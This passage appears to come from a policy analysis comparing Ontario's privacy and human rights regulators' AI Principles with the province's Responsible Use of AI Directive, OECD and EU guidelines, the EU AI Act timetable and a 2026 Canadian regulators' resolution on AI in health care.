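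The FPT Privacy Regulators have called for laws requiring AI governance, which would cover part of this in health care. Their resolution also urges developers to provide human oversight and a way to challenge outputs. For the triage tool, such a law would give the hospital's internal rules legal force, but a patient would still need somebody with the power to enforce them.

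## How the principles compare with other public rules for AI

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024, before the Principles appeared. It is still the only general set of AI rules that the province has made binding on public bodies, because the government has made no AI regulation under EDSTA. The Directive applies to ministries, provincial agencies and all their employees, but not to hospitals, universities, school boards or cities.

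The Management Board, a cabinet committee, issued the Directive and can exempt a ministry from all or part of it in exceptional circumstances. No outside body enforces it, although the Auditor General can report on whether ministries comply.

### How the Directive works

The Directive applies when a ministry uses AI to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions in one. It makes no difference whether staff built the tool, bought it or found it free online. Suppose a ministry wants an AI phone assistant for people with questions about disability benefits, because callers now wait 40 minutes. It would have to follow five steps:

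1. **State the objective.** The ministry writes down the problem and decides whether AI is justified. If half the callers only want to know when their payment will arrive, a text message might solve most of the problem.
2. **Identify the risks.** The assistant might wrongly tell someone that they don't qualify, and that person might never apply.
3. **Assess the risks.** The ministry sets a risk level, which determines how strict the safeguards should be.
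4. **Act.** It might let the assistant give payment dates but send every question about eligibility to a person.
5. **Report and monitor.** It keeps the risk assessment up to date and changes the safeguards when necessary.

Ministries also report their AI uses and risks every year to the ministry in charge of the Directive and work with it to publish a list. Because callers would deal directly with the assistant, the ministry using it would have to disclose that it uses AI and give people a way to ask about it.

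Two documents support the Directive. The AI Playbook explains how to meet each requirement, and the AI Workbook is a form that a ministry completes for each project. Some of the most demanding rules seem to come from these documents. The Auditor General of Ontario judged the face-verification service against three "AI Directive" requirements, including the use of representative data. The published Directive contains none of the three in that form, so they probably come from the Playbook. Someone who read only the Directive would not learn that ministries are supposed to choose products trained on representative data.

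### What the Principles add

The Principles' authors wrote them to align with other frameworks, including the Directive, according to *Principles for responsible use of AI released in Ontario* (2026). In their letter to the head of the civil service, IPC and OHRC describe the two texts as complementary. These are the main additions they point to:

| Subject | The Directive's principle | What the Principles add |
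|---|---|---|
| Testing | The system works as intended throughout its life | Independent verification in real operating conditions |
| Safety | Protection of personal and sensitive data | Prevention of harm to life, health, economic security and the environment |
| Equality | Respect for the Charter and the Code, informed by affected communities | Active steps toward equal outcomes, and a warning about uniform use |
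| Transparency | Information about how the government uses AI | Systems that are visible, understandable, explainable and traceable |
| Raising concerns | A process for the public and public servants | Protection from reprisal, and an independent body to report to |

The Principles call for "independent testing standards" but don't specify who should run the tests. In the letter, IPC and OHRC also explain that institutions must verify performance "rather than relying on assumptions or vendor assurances", so "independent" seems to mean independent of the vendor, which would let a ministry use its own staff. They add that a system works as intended only if it promotes substantive equality. If the phone assistant understood most callers but not people with speech affected by a stroke, it would not be working as intended, even if its average performance was good.

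The comparison exaggerates some of the gaps because it covers only the Directive's principles, not its definitions, requirements or list of roles. The Directive defines validity as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific use, which is nearly the Principles' wording. According to the letter, the Principles also add defined roles and structured risk assessment, but the Directive already assigns duties to nine officials or groups and sets out the five steps above. The Principles' clearest additions are the independent check, the human rights impact assessment, whistleblower protection and review by an outside body.

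The principles also add a power to switch a system off. The Directive gives an explicit power to stop an activity only to the chief information security officer, and only when there is an imminent and significant security risk. If the phone assistant kept giving wrong answers about eligibility, the Directive would not give any official the specific job of turning it off.

On two points the texts conflict, and the letter does not discuss either:

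- **Review of decisions.** Under the Principles, people should have at least a right of review when software decides their case. The Directive gives them a way to ask about the AI but "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". If a grant program has no appeal process in law, an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can ask how it works but can't make anyone reconsider.
- **Personal information.** Under the Directive, a ministry's use of personal data must be proportionate and reasonable, taking into account the potential benefit to Ontarians. Under the Principles, it may use only what its purpose requires. Suppose a caller's full medical history would make the assistant's answers slightly better. A ministry could argue under the Directive that the benefit outweighs the intrusion, but the Principles would rule this out. Since privacy law also generally requires necessity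 when a ministry collects information, the stricter rule is the safer one to follow.

The government could settle both conflicts when it reviews the Directive, which it must do at least every two years. The first review is therefore due in December 2026.

### Beneficial purpose and proportionality

The Directive also contains two requirements that the Principles lack. AI must benefit the people of Ontario, and its use must be justified and in proportion to a well-defined problem, which ministries are supposed to identify before they choose a technology.

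Suppose a ministry buys software that rates the tone of every news article about its work, but nobody uses the ratings. The software is accurate, secure, fair and well documented, and a named manager can switch it off. The ministry could satisfy all six Principles and still have wasted its money. Under the Directive, it should have noticed at the first step that there was no problem for the software to solve.

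The IPC and OHRC acknowledge in their letter that they have no separate principle of beneficial purpose. They say the public interest "forms the foundation" of their work and connects all six principles. That may well describe their motives, but it doesn't give an institution a test to apply before buying a system. Some of the Principles come close by requiring that a system be valid for a stated purpose and use only the personal information needed for it, but neither rule tests whether the purpose is worthwhile or whether something simpler would do.

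Their answer also covers only benefit. The letter repeats the Directive's requirement that use be proportionate but doesn't discuss it. The IPC already knew the idea, because in 2023 it had joined Canada's other privacy regulators in asking organizations to establish that their use of generative AI was necessary and proportionate.

There is a reasonable case for leaving both requirements out, because it is largely up to elected governments to decide whether a program is worth its cost, and neither watchdog exists to judge value for money. The omission hardly matters for ministries, which have to follow the Directive anyway. It matters much more for a hospital or university, which the Directive doesn't cover, because managers who rely on the Principles alone may never have to ask whether they need AI.

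The Directive's own test is far from strict. The ministry that wants to use AI first judges whether the use is justified, and a steering committee then checks the project against the government's AI strategy. The Auditor General of Ontario notes that the government wants to be the "most AI-enabled government in Canada", a goal that gives officials little encouragement to reject projects.

### When not to use AI at all

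Both texts give institutions some reasons to refuse a system. Under the Directive, ministries should use their understanding of possible discrimination to help decide "if and how" they use AI. The IPC and OHRC credit the Directive with addressing whether ministries should use AI at all, and take it to mean that ministries should not use a system that discriminates. Under the Principles, a system should pass its tests before deployment, so institutions should not deploy one that fails.

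But neither text bans any use outright. This is a serious gap for uses such as identifying everyone at a protest, because an accurate system would pass its tests. The Principles come closest to a ban where they warn against "unduly" targeting protesters.

The Auditor General of Ontario found the same gap in the government's AI strategy, a separate document from November 2024. The ministry had not identified any AI practices that the public service should prohibit, even though EDSTA allows regulations to prohibit practices. The strategy also lacked detailed timelines, measurable targets, a dedicated budget and any consideration of the environment. The Directive doesn't require ministries to consider energy use or emissions either. The Principles go further than both, since they at least list the environment among the things to monitor. The government did produce its strategy early, though.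 By September 2025, only Quebec and the federal government also had a dedicated public AI strategy for their public sectors.

The Directive's fifth step already requires ministries to monitor risks, but the ministry in charge had not decided who would follow up on projects after the steering committee endorsed them, or when they would do so. The audit took place during the Directive's first year, which may partly explain this.

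The ministry agreed to strengthen the strategy. It said the early version had focused on the technology needed to put AI into operation, and that it would add standards, governance and accountability structures, clear priorities and a timetable for reviews. It did not mention prohibited uses or commit to tracking, though the new accountability structures might cover tracking. The auditor had only asked the ministry to study other strategies and adopt "similar elements" where they applied, so the ministry could carry out the recommendation in full without banning any uses.

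### The OECD principles and the European ethics guidelines

Two sets of non-binding international guidelines cover many of the same topics as Ontario's principles. The OECD's member countries adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. An expert group set up by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019.

The OECD principles and the European guidelines both treat public benefit as a separate requirement. The OECD's first principle covers inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and the European guidelines include societal and environmental well-being among their seven requirements. The Directive is closer to these texts than the Principles are.

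The Principles are the strictest on explanations. The OECD expects information about what led to a result where this is "feasible and useful". The European guidelines accept that some systems can't be explained and suggest other measures for them, such as audits and good records. The Principles make no exception. A hospital would therefore find either international text easier to satisfy if its triage tool were safer than the alternatives but its results couldn't be explained.

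Under the European guidelines, an organization that faces a conflict between requirements should weigh it openly and record its reasoning. If it can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. The Principles rank all six standards equally and have no such procedure, although Ontario could add this one without changing anything else. The guidelines also call for protecting trade unions and other outside groups that report concerns, while the Principles protect only "members of institutions".

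### The EU's binding law

The EU's AI Act turns many of these ideas into law. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on others according to their risk. The Auditor General of Ontario cites four of its bans as a contrast with Ontario's strategy:

- social scoring by governments, which means rating people's behaviour or characteristics and using the score to grant or restrict access to goods and services;
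- AI that manipulates people's behaviour in a way that causes harm;
- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities;
- live remote identification of people in public places by police, for example from their faces, with narrow exceptions.

The Act also lists its high-risk uses, which include software that assesses eligibility for public benefits, triages emergency patients or monitors exams for cheating. Under the Principles, each institution decides for itself which uses are high-risk.

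However, clear bans can be narrow. Unless an exception applied, the ban on live identification would stop police from scanning faces during a march, but not from filming it and matching the faces the next day, which the Act treats as high-risk rather than banning. The Principles' vague word "unduly" could cover both practices, but it leaves the police to judge their own conduct.

The EU has also delayed much of the law. Its timetable changed in July 2026, when an amending regulation came into force:

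| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, which raise the total from eight to ten |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The National Law Review reports the new date for stand-alone systems, and the trade association Leaseurope reports the later date for products in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the law taking full effect in 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, so it was not a general retreat.

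Because of the delay, a European university that monitors exams with AI has none of the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. Until then, privacy and discrimination law are the main legal limits on that monitoring, as they are in Ontario. But the European university knows which duties are coming and when, while Ontario has set no date for its AI regulations. The Act's penalties may be weaker for public bodies than for companies, because each EU country decides to what extent it can fine its public authorities.

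### The 2026 resolution on AI in health

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds have since applied the same six principles to health care. They adopted a resolution on AI in health on 15 September 2026, at their annual meeting in Ottawa, and announced it on 29 October. They use Ontario's names for the six principles, with privacy first, and cite Ontario's document in a list of recent guidance, alongside work from Alberta, British Columbia and Yukon.

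The resolution addresses vendors much more directly than the Principles do. It calls on developers to know where their training data came from and that they obtained it lawfully. It also asks them not to design products that push users into choices against their own privacy interests, and to make it possible to audit systems and test them routinely in real use. The regulators behind the resolution include the federal commissioner, who, unlike the IPC, oversees most software companies.

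OIPC BC's *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026) also covers research, which the Principles do not discuss separately. In it, the regulators say they want national research agencies to update their ethics policies for AI studies that involve people. They also ask research ethics boards to train their members to judge such studies, and researchers to share the outcomes of their work. The regulators promise to coordinate enforcement and guidance where they can.

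The regulators have called for health AI laws, and they want governments to consult the local privacy regulator and the public, especially vulnerable groups, while drafting them. They also want the laws to balance the six principles with "support for innovation". The Principles contain no such balance, and a government could use the phrase to defend weaker rules.

The human rights principle has less institutional support in the resolution than in Ontario. The OHRC helped write the Principles, but only privacy regulators issued the resolution, and they generally can't rule on discrimination. British Columbia's commissioner, Michael Harvey, included the other five principles but not human rights when he listed the qualities that health AI should have, though this was only a short statement in a news release. However, Kosseim warned of biases that harm marginalized groups in the version of the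 release published by the Yukon Information and Privacy Commissioner.

The resolution is good evidence that regulators across Canada accept the six principles as a common vocabulary. It is weaker evidence of Ontario's influence, because the IPC is one of those regulators and they also drew on several other documents. It is not evidence that any hospital now tests its tools better or that any government will pass a law. Evidence of better testing would have to come from published test results, findings from complaints or a follow-up audit.

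Supply Ontario told the Auditor General of Ontario that it would review the IPC's guidelines and apply best practices when it buys AI scribes. Even if it does so, this may not show that the Principles made a difference, because the IPC has separate guidance on scribes.
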